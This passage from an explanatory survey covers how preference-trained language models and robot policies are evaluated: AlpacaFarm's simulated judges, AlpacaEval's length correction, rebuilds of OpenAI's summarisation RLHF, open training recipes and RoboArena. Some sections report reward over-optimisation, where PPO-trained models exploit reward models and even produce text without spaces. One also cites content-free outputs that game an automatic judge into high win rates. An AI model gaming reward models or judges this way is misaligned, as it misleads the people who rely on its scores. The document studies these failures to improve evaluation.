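- 10,000 instructions with answers, for supervised training
- 10,000 instructions for which judges compare pairs of answers
- 20,000 instructions without answers, for methods that generate their own
- 2,000 examples for tuning

All the methods start from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. Supervised training on the first set produces SFT 10k. This training is behavioural cloning, with the next piece of text as the action. SFT 10k then generates two answers to each instruction in the second set, and judges pick the better one.

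Three of the supplied methods learn directly from these verdicts. Binary FeedME continues supervised training on the winning answers. Binary reward conditioning trains on winners and losers, each marked as such, and then asks the model for a "winner". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) maximises

E[log σ(β log(p(yw | x) / p₀(yw | x)) − β log(p(yl | x) / p₀(yl | x)))],

where yw is the winning answer to instruction x, yl is the losing one, p is the model in training, p₀ is SFT 10k, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(p/p₀) in place of a rating, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

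The other methods train a reward model first. Best-of-n generates n answers, usually 1,024, and returns the one with the highest reward. Expert iteration trains the model to imitate answers chosen this way. Quark repeatedly trains on the highest-scoring group of the model's own answers. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, maximises

E[R(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))],

where R is the reward and the second term penalises the model for moving away from SFT 10k.

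### How the simulated judges work

A simulated judge is a language model prompted with an instruction, two answers and guidance on what makes an answer good. Dubois and colleagues made 13 judges, five with GPT-4, four with ChatGPT and four with text-davinci-003. Their prompts differ in wording and in the number of worked examples. One explicitly favours long answers and another favours short ones. The program randomises the order of the two answers because the models tend to favour whichever comes first.

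When the verdicts are for training, the program also reverses a quarter of them at random. For half of the pairs, it picks a verdict at random instead of using a simulated judge, and half of those verdicts are the opposite of what the judge would have given. This halves the cost from $12 to $6 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for human judges.

Without the reversals, the simulated judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person. Dubois and colleagues had picked the 16 people from 34 Mechanical Turk workers for agreeing with the researchers' own verdicts more than 70% of the time, so they were not typical internet users.

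### Why the researchers added noise

A reward model only approximates what judges prefer. The more answers best-of-n chooses from, the more likely it is to pick one that the reward model scores too highly. PPO can likewise learn to write such answers. This is called over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

With both human comparisons and the noisy simulated judges, the win rate rose at first and then fell as optimisation went further. With a single GPT-4 judge and no added noise, the win rate never fell. A researcher who relied on that judge would have trained for too long and concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than PPO, although PPO was better with human feedback.

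Dubois and colleagues suspect that a consistent judge's preferences are easier for a reward model to learn. They found that a single verdict differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 10% for the GPT-4 judge, 26% for the 13 judges, and 43% for those 13 judges after the program reversed a quarter of their verdicts.

The reversals mattered more than the variety of judges, since without them even the pool of 13 showed no over-optimisation. The researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the verdicts and kept 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the decline. Because they fitted the simulator to this feature of the human data, the match is weak evidence that it would predict other features. Random reversals are also unrealistic, since people presumably disagree most about pairs of similar quality, while the program reverses easy verdicts as often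 as hard ones.

The noise makes the simulator less suitable for producing a finished chatbot. Human judges preferred the PPO model trained on noisy simulated verdicts to text-davinci-003 43% of the time, compared with 44% for SFT 10k, the model PPO training started from. PPO reached 50% when trained on verdicts from the consistent GPT-4 judge and 55% when trained on human verdicts.

The 43% is also a reason for caution about the simulated judges. They had given what appears to be the same PPO model a win rate of 46.8%, ten points above SFT 10k, while people saw no improvement.

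### How well the simulated ranking matched the human one

The main test compared two complete workflows. Simulated judges supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts in one, and people supplied them in the other. The table shows how often judges preferred each system to text-davinci-003, with a standard error of about 1.7 points for most systems.

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
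|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| text-davinci-001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, untrained | 11.3% | 6.5% |

SFT 52k had supervised training on all 52,000 examples. Dubois and colleagues write of eleven models, but their results give both win rates for only these ten. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. The formula is

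ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. Two neighbouring pairs change places: PPO with ChatGPT, and SFT 10k with SFT 52k. Σd² is therefore 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/990 = 0.98.

This correlation overstates how much the test shows, because easy cases raise it. Any sensible judge can tell GPT-4 from untrained LLaMA. Without the four systems that the researchers did not train themselves, the correlation across the remaining six is 0.94. Two of those six, SFT 10k and SFT 52k, learned only from example answers, so the source of the comparisons could not affect their training. Only the other four, PPO, best-of-1,024, expert iteration and binary FeedME, test whether simulated feedback can replace human feedback in training.

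Those four came out in the same order both times, which would happen by chance once in 24. Of the 720 possible orders for the six, only 6 match the human order at least as closely as the simulated order did. So the agreement is probably real, but its strength is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.94 over six systems runs from about 0.55 to 0.99.

Quark and binary reward conditioning did badly in development, so the researchers never tested them with people. The test therefore could not show whether the simulator had wrongly rejected a good method. DPO has no human result either, although it tied with PPO in simulation.

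Simulation can also rank methods correctly but misjudge the size of their effects. Binary FeedME barely changed SFT 10k's win rate in simulation but lowered it by 6.4 points with human feedback. Expert iteration raised it by 5.2 points in simulation and 1.4 with human feedback. The best training settings differed too. PPO's penalty for moving away from SFT 10k was 0.002 in simulation and 0.02 with human feedback, so a researcher who switches to human comparisons has to tune the method again.

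The human workflow cost $3,000 once for the training comparisons and $242 for each model evaluated. At the simulated prices, the same work would cost about $60 and $10. These savings make AlpacaFarm useful for discarding clearly bad ideas, but the evidence doesn't support using it to choose between two good methods.

### From AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval

AlpacaFarm's automatic test uses 805 instructions from five public collections. To check that these resembled real requests, Dubois and colleagues compared scores on them with scores on 200 instructions that people had typed into Alpaca's public demo. The two sets of scores matched closely (r² = 0.97). Because simulated judges produced both sets, the comparison supports the choice of instructions but does not test the judges.

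The team turned the test into a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval. A model's score is its win rate against one reference model, so it doesn't change when other models join, unlike BASALT's standardised scores. But a strong model eventually wins nearly every comparison. In the first version, GPT-4 beat text-davinci-003 95.3% of the time, which left little room to measure improvement. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge, and the score is the average probability the judge assigns to the new model's answer being better.

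According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the original GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for individual people. A model can score higher than a person because it is more consistent. But a rule that always picks the longer answer scores 62.2%, so much of the judge's agreement with people may reflect a preference for length. The documentation also reports a correlation of 0.97 between the judge's ranking and the human one, but calls it "not very reliable" because it is based on only nine models.

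People had a similar preference for long answers, so the designers did not correct for it at first. This bias is more serious on a leaderboard because developers can exploit it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the reference model to be concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

### The length correction

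The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. For each model, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(new model wins) = σ(a + b × tanh(ΔL / s) + c × d).

Here, a is the model's general advantage over the reference, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so an already much longer answer gains little from extra length. The last term accounts for each instruction's difficulty, d. The program then sets ΔL to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

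Suppose a is −0.4, b is 1 and the new model's answer is one standard deviation longer. Ignoring difficulty, the predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. At equal length it is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model would have appeared better than the reference only because its answer was longer.

The correction narrowed the reference model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places; that model's answers were little more than half as long as the reference's. But its range narrowed only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining range may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

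The correlation with Chatbot Arena, the human reference ranking, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be chance. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, found a correlation of only 0.91 among 20 top models. LMSYS was promoting a rival benchmark, but removing weak, easily ranked models should lower the correlation anyway.

A regression on length also can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it removes some of a model's real advantage when its answers are longer because they are more informative. Length also still affected scores after the correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's corrected score between 23% and 29%. More seriously, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that outputs with no useful content could reach a corrected win rate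 of 86.5%.

Judges may also favour their own answers. Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large to judge the same five models. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order. However, the five models were far apart in quality, and self-preference matters most when two models are close.

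### How well newer judges agree with people

Simulated and human judges still disagree, even with stronger models. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own fields, spending over an hour on each comparison. An automatic grader trained for the task agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time.

How often a simulated judge agrees with people depends heavily on the model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time and Claude-4-Sonnet 50.0%. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 samples, but the gap is large enough to matter. Researchers who switch judges should first check the new one against human judgments.

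Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe),

where po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.48 between GPT-5.4 and the human majority. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, still below the 0.72 between human experts.

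Simulated judges do better with specific questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a simulated judge checking whether chatbot responses broke given rules agreed with people 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% agreement between people. *MKA* (2026), which scores professional tasks against pass-or-fail criteria, reports a kappa of 0.91 between its simulated judge and people. The people agreed almost perfectly with one another, so the criteria evidently left little to personal judgement. These results are a good reason to use simulated judges where such criteria exist.

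On very subjective questions, a simulated judge may represent a group better than one person does. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked 288 people which arguments were better. Pairs of people agreed 56% of the time, while the simulated judge matched the majority 72% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority's judgments vary less than an individual's. A fairer test compared the judge with a person excluded from the group. In 84% of cases, the judge matched the rest of the group at least as well as that person did.

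A high correlation can also hide a constant error. If a judge gives every answer one point less than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs but never match. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of these agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another.

Adding more judges has limited benefit. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that a majority vote of eight untrained judges matched human judgements less well than a single small model trained on human preferences. Models that make the same mistakes don't correct one another. AlpacaFarm's 13 judges probably had this problem, because their verdicts clustered by the three underlying models. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), in which 66 models judge one another, reports a more encouraging correlation of up to 97% with human judgements. But that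 is its best result, and a ranking of so many models can be nearly right even if the judges often get individual pairs wrong.

A judge with 65% agreement can produce a useful leaderboard because random errors largely cancel over 805 instructions, leaving a standard error of at most about 1.8 points. But a consistent preference for longer answers doesn't cancel, no matter how many instructions the benchmark has.

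### Whether researchers still use AlpacaEval

The official leaderboard no longer helps anyone choose between the newest chatbots. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, dates its last update to 27 December 2024 and notes that it covers no frontier models released in 2026. Researchers still use the 805 instructions to compare training methods on small models, but they no longer run the same test:

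| Paper | Judge | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* | GPT-4o | Two references, including GPT-4o |
| *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* | GPT-4.1 mini | Each model before preference training |

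*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the original judge so that it can reuse scores from an earlier paper. Reusing scores this way works only as long as OpenAI keeps that judge available. The paper's method gets a corrected win rate of 49.0%, against 48.2% for DPO, a lead too small to mean much.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) warns that its scores can't be compared with the leaderboard or with other papers, and that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena does not apply to its judge. The same caution applies to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where DPO scores 16.4%, and to *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), which reports only uncorrected win rates. Each paper can still compare its own methods fairly, because the same judge scores all of them. *PLC-DPO*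 (2026) saves money by using only the first 200 instructions, which doubles the standard error to about 3.5 points.

Changing the judge can reverse a conclusion. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated models that the developers of SimPO, a relative of DPO, had trained with several preference-learning methods and released. It used Arena-Hard, another automatic benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every one of these models scored lower than the model that had only supervised training, although they had beaten it on AlpacaEval 2.0. The paper therefore kept AlpacaEval 2.0 as a main test. This keeps its results comparable with earlier work, but leaves open whether preference training had improved the answers or only fitted them to the preferences of an older judge. Human comparisons of the same released models could settle this. BASALT's rules require people for the final evaluation, and AlpacaEval's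 documentation advises against relying on its scores for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

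## Rebuilding OpenAI's summarisation experiment from public data

Unlike AlpacaFarm, OpenAI's 2020 experiment in summarising Reddit posts did not come with its training code. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) published the posts and the human judgements, but anyone who wanted to repeat the training had to write their own code. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did this with newer language models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and listed 25 details that anyone writing a new implementation has to settle.

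### The 2020 experiment

People who write long posts on the discussion website Reddit often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon and colleagues used these summaries as demonstrations. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and set aside about 5% for testing.

A language model first learned to imitate the summaries. Contractors then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Finally, the summariser was trained with PPO to score higher on the reward model. This last step took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics card for the larger of the two summarisers.

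The researchers trained the contractors who judged the summaries, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing the post, each contractor wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. On one set of comparisons, contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

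These judges preferred summaries from a PPO model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time. For a PPO model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%, or 65% after a correction for summary length.

The repository for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) provides the filtered posts, 64,832 comparisons and the judges' verdicts from the evaluation. It also has code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised, reward and PPO models. OpenAI has since archived the repository and expects no updates.

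### Details that a new implementation has to settle

Huang and colleagues kept OpenAI's posts and comparisons but started from Pythia, a family of open language models. Where the paper left out details, they consulted OpenAI's released code, including the training code of an earlier project from 2019, which Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) had already rebuilt in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

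The 2024 team measured the effect of only one of the details below, reward whitening. For most of the others, they explain why a wrong choice should do harm.

**Padding.** Training code processes texts in batches and fills the shorter ones with a padding token so that all have the same length. The loss skips these tokens because they contain nothing to learn. Many programmers reuse the end-of-text token as padding, so the loss also skips the real end-of-text token after each summary. The model then never learns to stop and often keeps writing. Stiennon and colleagues describe the padding before a post but not the padding after a summary. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token, and their models do learn to stop.

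The reward model is trained only on its scores at the end-of-text token, so its scores at other positions are meaningless. In one example, a finished summary scores 0.65, but the scores at earlier tokens go as low as −7. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. The 2019 code gives such a summary a fixed score of −1, and Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did the same in 2020.

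Because an unfinished summary scores −1, the zero point of the reward scale matters. Like Bradley–Terry ratings, a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so typical summaries could just as well score −10 as +10. If they scored −10, PPO would teach the model never to finish. Stiennon and colleagues report that they address this by shifting the scores so that the Reddit users' summaries average zero, but a programmer could easily mistake this for a cosmetic step. Even with the shift, the −1 is not always a penalty. One finished summary from a supervised model in the rebuild scored −3.4, so it would have earned more if left unfinished.

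**Dropout.** PPO generates a batch of summaries and then updates the model several times on that batch. To keep the updates small, it calculates for each token the ratio

p(token, updated model) / p(token, model that wrote the summary).

Once this ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, PPO no longer rewards the model for moving further in that direction. Before the first update, the two models are identical, so every ratio should be 1. But dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the same model gives a different probability each time. If dropout raises the logarithm of a probability by 0.3, the ratio starts at 1.35, already outside the range. Dropout also adds noise to the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off. The 2020 paper's list of training settings doesn't mention it.

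**Reward whitening.** The 2019 code rescales the rewards in each batch before PPO uses them:

r′ = (r − m) / s + m,

where r is the reward at one token, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without this step. With it, the summaries were shorter and won fewer comparisons. Among summaries of similar length, there was little difference.

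The formula may explain why. Suppose every summary in a batch has 40 tokens and gets a reward of 4.5 at the last token and nothing before it, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Then m is 0.11 and s is 0.70. Whitening changes the last token's reward to 6.4 and each earlier token's to −0.05, so each extra token now carries a small penalty, whereas length had no effect before. Two teams that differ only in this optional line of code could therefore report different win rates for the same method.

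**Learning rate.** This setting determines how far each update moves the model. If the steps are too large, PPO can quickly reach kinds of text that the reward model has never learned to score. Stiennon and colleagues give their learning rates. For supervised training and the reward model, they chose them by testing at least seven values. Huang and colleagues used one rate for everything. The table gives the rates in millionths:

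| Training step | Original, 1.3 billion | Original, 6.7 billion | Rebuild, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 63.5 | 28.3 | 3 |
| Reward model | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| PPO | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The larger models trained well at the common rate, so the method doesn't seem to depend on careful tuning at those sizes. The common rate may be a poor choice for the smallest model, but the team tried no other.

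The paper's text can also be ambiguous. The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer, and Stiennon and colleagues draw this layer's starting weights from N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the model. Huang and colleagues call this a typo because the released code has 1/√(d + 1), but the two agree if the paper's formula gives the variance and the code gives the standard deviation. A programmer who took the paper's value for a standard deviation would start the final layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter model with weights 45 times too small. Stiennon and colleagues found that the starting weights and the order of the data affected the results, so they trained each reward model with between three and ten seeds and kept the best.

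Rebuilders can also overlook details that are in the paper. According to the 2020 appendix, the posts for PPO came from a set of 287,790, larger than the set for supervised training because PPO doesn't need a human summary for each post. Huang and colleagues made "an educated guess" that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 posts from supervised training. The original run produced a million summaries, which is about 3.7 per post for the larger set, after removing the 5% for testing, and 8.6 for the smaller one. Another rebuild, Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, ran PPO on the 6,447 posts of the development set and used the average reward on the same posts to choose which model to keep. This favours a model that has learned to exploit the reward model on those posts. Nobody seems to have measured how much the choice of posts matters.

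### What the rebuild found

Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with four seeds each. The table shows how often their reward models agreed with the stored human verdicts, and with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model:

| Size | People, Reddit posts | People, news articles | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% | 73% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 68.6% | 77% |

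These figures are close to the original ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of a reward model added about 1.8 points of accuracy. In the rebuild, accuracy rises 6.1 points over the 2.8 doublings from the smallest model to the largest, or 2.2 points per doubling. On news articles, which neither team had used for training, the original reward models reached 62.4% with 1.3 billion parameters and 66.5% with 6.7 billion. Because OpenAI published the verdicts, Huang and colleagues could make this check without hiring anyone.

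GPT-3.5 judged the finished summarisers by comparing each model's summary with the Reddit user's own, in random order. The win rate rose with model size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of the time. The models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The same judge assessed the old and new models, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but both of the better models are more than twice the size of OpenAI's.

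Two of the four smallest models failed, with win rates under 20%. They had earned a higher reward in training than the other two, but they had moved very far from the supervised model and wrote strings of words without spaces. AlpacaFarm also reports this kind of over-optimisation. A team that trained only one small model might have concluded that the method works, or that it doesn't, depending on the seed. Four runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 15% to 85%.

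The team also trained DPO models on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three sizes and with all four seeds, DPO's implicit reward predicted the human verdicts less accurately than a separate reward model did. One suspected reason is that DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to express a preference, while a reward model only has to change one score.

### What the change of judge leaves open

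Huang and colleagues' work, which they call a reproduction, is a replication under the National Academies' definitions because it used new code and new starting models with the original demonstrations and comparisons. It confirms that larger models imitate the summaries better, predict human choices better and, after PPO, win more comparisons.

The reproduction does not confirm that people prefer the results. Trained contractors made the judgements behind the original figure of about 70% for the larger model, while GPT-3.5 made those behind the new figure of nearly 80%, so comparing the two doesn't show which model is better. Huang and colleagues found that longer summaries won more often, but could not tell whether those summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was biased towards length.

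The smallest models' results are the hardest to interpret. Their reward models agreed with people 63% of the time but with GPT-3.5, the final judge, less than half the time. PPO therefore trained these summarisers to satisfy reward models that often disagreed with the judge. People might have rated some of the summarisers higher than GPT-3.5 did, though they would be unlikely to rate the text without spaces any higher.

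A human check need not be expensive. About 300 comparisons per model would usually be enough to distinguish a true win rate of 70% from one of 80%. At the price AlpacaFarm's researchers paid, these would cost $90 per model, though judges as carefully trained as OpenAI's would cost more. It would make sense to include OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's contractors gave it a 61% win rate in 2020, so its new score would show how far the new judges' standards differ from theirs.

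The rebuild also collected no new comparisons. In 2020, the contractors judged summaries from OpenAI's own models, including some already trained with PPO, and the team retrained its reward models as new judgments came in. The rebuild trained its Pythia reward models on those old summaries, then used them to score new ones from a different family of models. If new judges had compared the Pythia models' summaries during training, they might have caught the text without spaces early.

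### Open training recipes since then

Some developers now publish a chatbot's whole training process, so outsiders don't have to guess the details. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, has published several, including the one for Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists Tülu 3's public checkpoints (saved copies of the model): one after supervised training, one after DPO and the finished model.

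Tülu 3 covers only the later stages of training, because it starts from Meta's model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also releases the text used to train its base models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the chatbots built on these models then go through supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, much of the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example to a maths problem, instead of from a model of human preferences.

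Ettinger and colleagues point out that if a base model's training data included a benchmark's questions, further training with meaningless rewards can raise the model's score on that benchmark as much as training with correct ones. A researcher who can't search the original data may then credit the training method with answers the model had memorised. For one set of Olmo 3 models, the team removed any overlap between the reinforcement learning data and the earlier training data so that others can study the method without this problem.

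The three releases share different parts of the workflow:

| | OpenAI, 2020 | Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Olmo 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Filtered Reddit posts | OpenAI's | Data for supervised training |
| Comparisons | 64,832 human verdicts | OpenAI's | Pairs of better and worse answers |
| Code | For running the models | For training | For training, data processing and evaluation |
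| Models | One size, after each step | Every size and seed, after each step | Checkpoints from every stage |
| Training logs | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Human verdicts | Prompt for GPT-3.5 | Code for running the benchmarks |

Intermediate checkpoints make it much easier to find an error. If an outsider's final model scores lower than the published one, they can compare the checkpoints from each stage to see where the two models start to differ. They can also start from a published checkpoint and repeat only the next stage.

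Without that option, few groups could afford to try. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 graphics cards, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The stages after the base model took nine of those days and cost about $440,000, including repeated runs to find good settings. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, released in December 2025, had a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 cards. At the same price of $2 per card per hour, that adds $226,000.

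Unlike the 2020 release, Olmo 3 does not include human judgements of the finished models. Of the 16 benchmarks in the main results for Olmo 3.1 Think, only AlpacaEval 2.0 is based on preferences, and those come from a simulated judge. Scores on maths problems are easier to reproduce because the right answers don't depend on the judge, but they don't measure whether people like the chatbot's answers.

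The closest 2026 successor is Apertus 1.5, from a Swiss project. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), its training data is known and its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. Unlike Olmo 3, it was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO. Ai2's releases from late 2026 serve other purposes. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small base models without chatbot training, and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents an agent for searching and reporting, with its code and data.

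Outsiders use the checkpoints. *Represented but misread* compares checkpoints from OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 to track a change in the models from stage to stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* records the exact version of every downloaded model. Ai2 credits independent researchers with finding unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge in its open models.

Studies of this kind use the released models without testing whether the released data and code produce them. It is unclear whether anyone outside Ai2 has rerun Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 from start to finish and obtained the published scores. A test needing much less compute would be to take the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint from after supervised training, run the DPO stage with several seeds and compare the results with Ai2's own DPO checkpoint.

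## RoboArena and the comparison of robot policies across laboratories

A released chatbot gives much the same answers on any suitable computer, but a robot arm's success also depends on the table, the lighting and the objects in front of it. Robotics researchers can therefore share demonstrations and training code more easily than they can share a test. RoboArena, which started in 2025, ranks robot policies by blind comparisons that several universities run on their own robots. Roboticists call an agent a "policy", which here means a program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements.

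### Choosing which checkpoint to test

An earlier project, robomimic, did most of its testing in simulation. With *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released demonstrations, training code and trained models for tasks such as lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin and hanging a wrench on a hook. People recorded the demonstrations by controlling the arm remotely. One experienced operator supplied 200 for each simulated task, and six operators of mixed skill together supplied another 300 for each of the four easier tasks.

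The simulator tracks the position of every object, so a script can check whether an attempt succeeded. Anyone can retrain a policy and measure its success rate without hiring judges. Mandlekar and colleagues used this automatic scoring to compare six learning algorithms on the same recordings. In a task where two arms hand over a hammer, plain behavioural cloning succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 71% for a version with memory of earlier steps.

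Training code saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, and researchers must choose which one to test. In most supervised learning, they pick the one with the lowest validation loss, which is the training loss calculated on examples held back from training. Mandlekar and colleagues found that this worked badly for robots. When they tested the checkpoints in the simulator, the one with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% below the best one's. If the best checkpoint succeeded 80% of the time, for example, the chosen one would succeed between 0% and 72% of the time. Taking the last checkpoint was no better.

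A likely reason is that the few decisive steps, such as closing the gripper, barely affect the average loss, as with BASALT's waterfalls. The loss also covers only the operator's path, so it doesn't measure whether the policy can recover after a small error takes the arm off that path.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint is therefore part of the workflow, like the data and the code. Two laboratories could train on the same data with the same code and report very different results because one tested 40 checkpoints and the other tested only the last.

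Reporting the best result from many checkpoints also inflates the score. For policies that received the objects' positions directly, Mandlekar and colleagues ran 50 attempts on each of 40 checkpoints and reported the highest success rate. If all 40 had a true success rate of 70%, the highest measured rate would still be about 83% on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new attempts would remove this bias.

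On real robots, such a search takes too long. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that a startup with six robots needed a day and a half for 160 trials. At that rate, the 2,000 attempts for one robomimic training run would take 19 days. On a real arm, Mandlekar and colleagues tested only the last checkpoint, with 30 attempts per task. The can policy succeeded in 73% of its attempts, compared with 98% for the same method in simulation. But the simulated figure is for the best checkpoint, so part of the gap may come from how the checkpoint was chosen.

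### Why laboratories can't copy a physical test

BASALT's fixed seeds recreate a starting world exactly, but a laboratory working with a real table can only try to put the same objects in the same places under similar light.

When training the can policy, Mandlekar and colleagues shifted the camera images slightly at random. The policy succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts on the real arm with this step, but only 8 of 30 without it. A policy that relies so heavily on where things appear in the image may fail in another laboratory, where nobody can mount the camera at exactly the same height and angle.

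Robots of the same model differ too. According to Understanding Robots, some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position.

Researchers have tried to get around this with detailed set-up manuals, robots at one site that outsiders can use remotely, and in-person contests. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) object in *RoboArena* that all of these restrict the test to a few tasks and scenes. This is a serious limitation for "generalist" policies, which are meant to follow any instruction in any room.

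### How RoboArena's comparisons work

The RoboArena laboratories share a type of robot and a set of demonstrations. *DROID* (2024) presents 76,000 recordings of people controlling a robot arm in 564 scenes in 52 buildings. The recordings total 350 hours and average about 17 seconds each. The robot is a Franka arm with a gripper, mounted on a movable table, with a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the table. Several universities already own one, and the data, the training code and a guide to building the robot are public.

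Atreya and colleagues included all the public policies they knew of that work on this robot in new places without further training. There were seven, built on either π0, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, or PaliGemma, a model that takes in images and text. A comparison has four steps:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and sends only the internet addresses of the computers that run them.
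2. The evaluator arranges a scene, decides on a task and writes an instruction.
3. The evaluator runs the first policy until it finishes or time runs out, puts everything back as closely as possible, and runs the second.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and explains the choice in writing.

Evaluators don't know which policies they are testing, so they can't favour one by name. However, teams are expected to host the policies they enter, so a team that also evaluates might recognise its own policy by the address.

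Running both policies in the same scene removes the scene's difficulty from the comparison. Suppose three quarters of the variance in progress scores comes from differences between scenes and one quarter from chance. Using the same scenes for both policies then leaves only the variance from chance, so evaluators need a quarter as many trials to get the same precision as they would with different scenes. Pairing doesn't help when a scene suits one policy more than the other, so evaluators still need many scenes to average that out.

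### A rating model with task difficulty

The Bradley–Terry model ignores the task, so Atreya and colleagues extended it. Their model assumes that every comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks, 60 by default:

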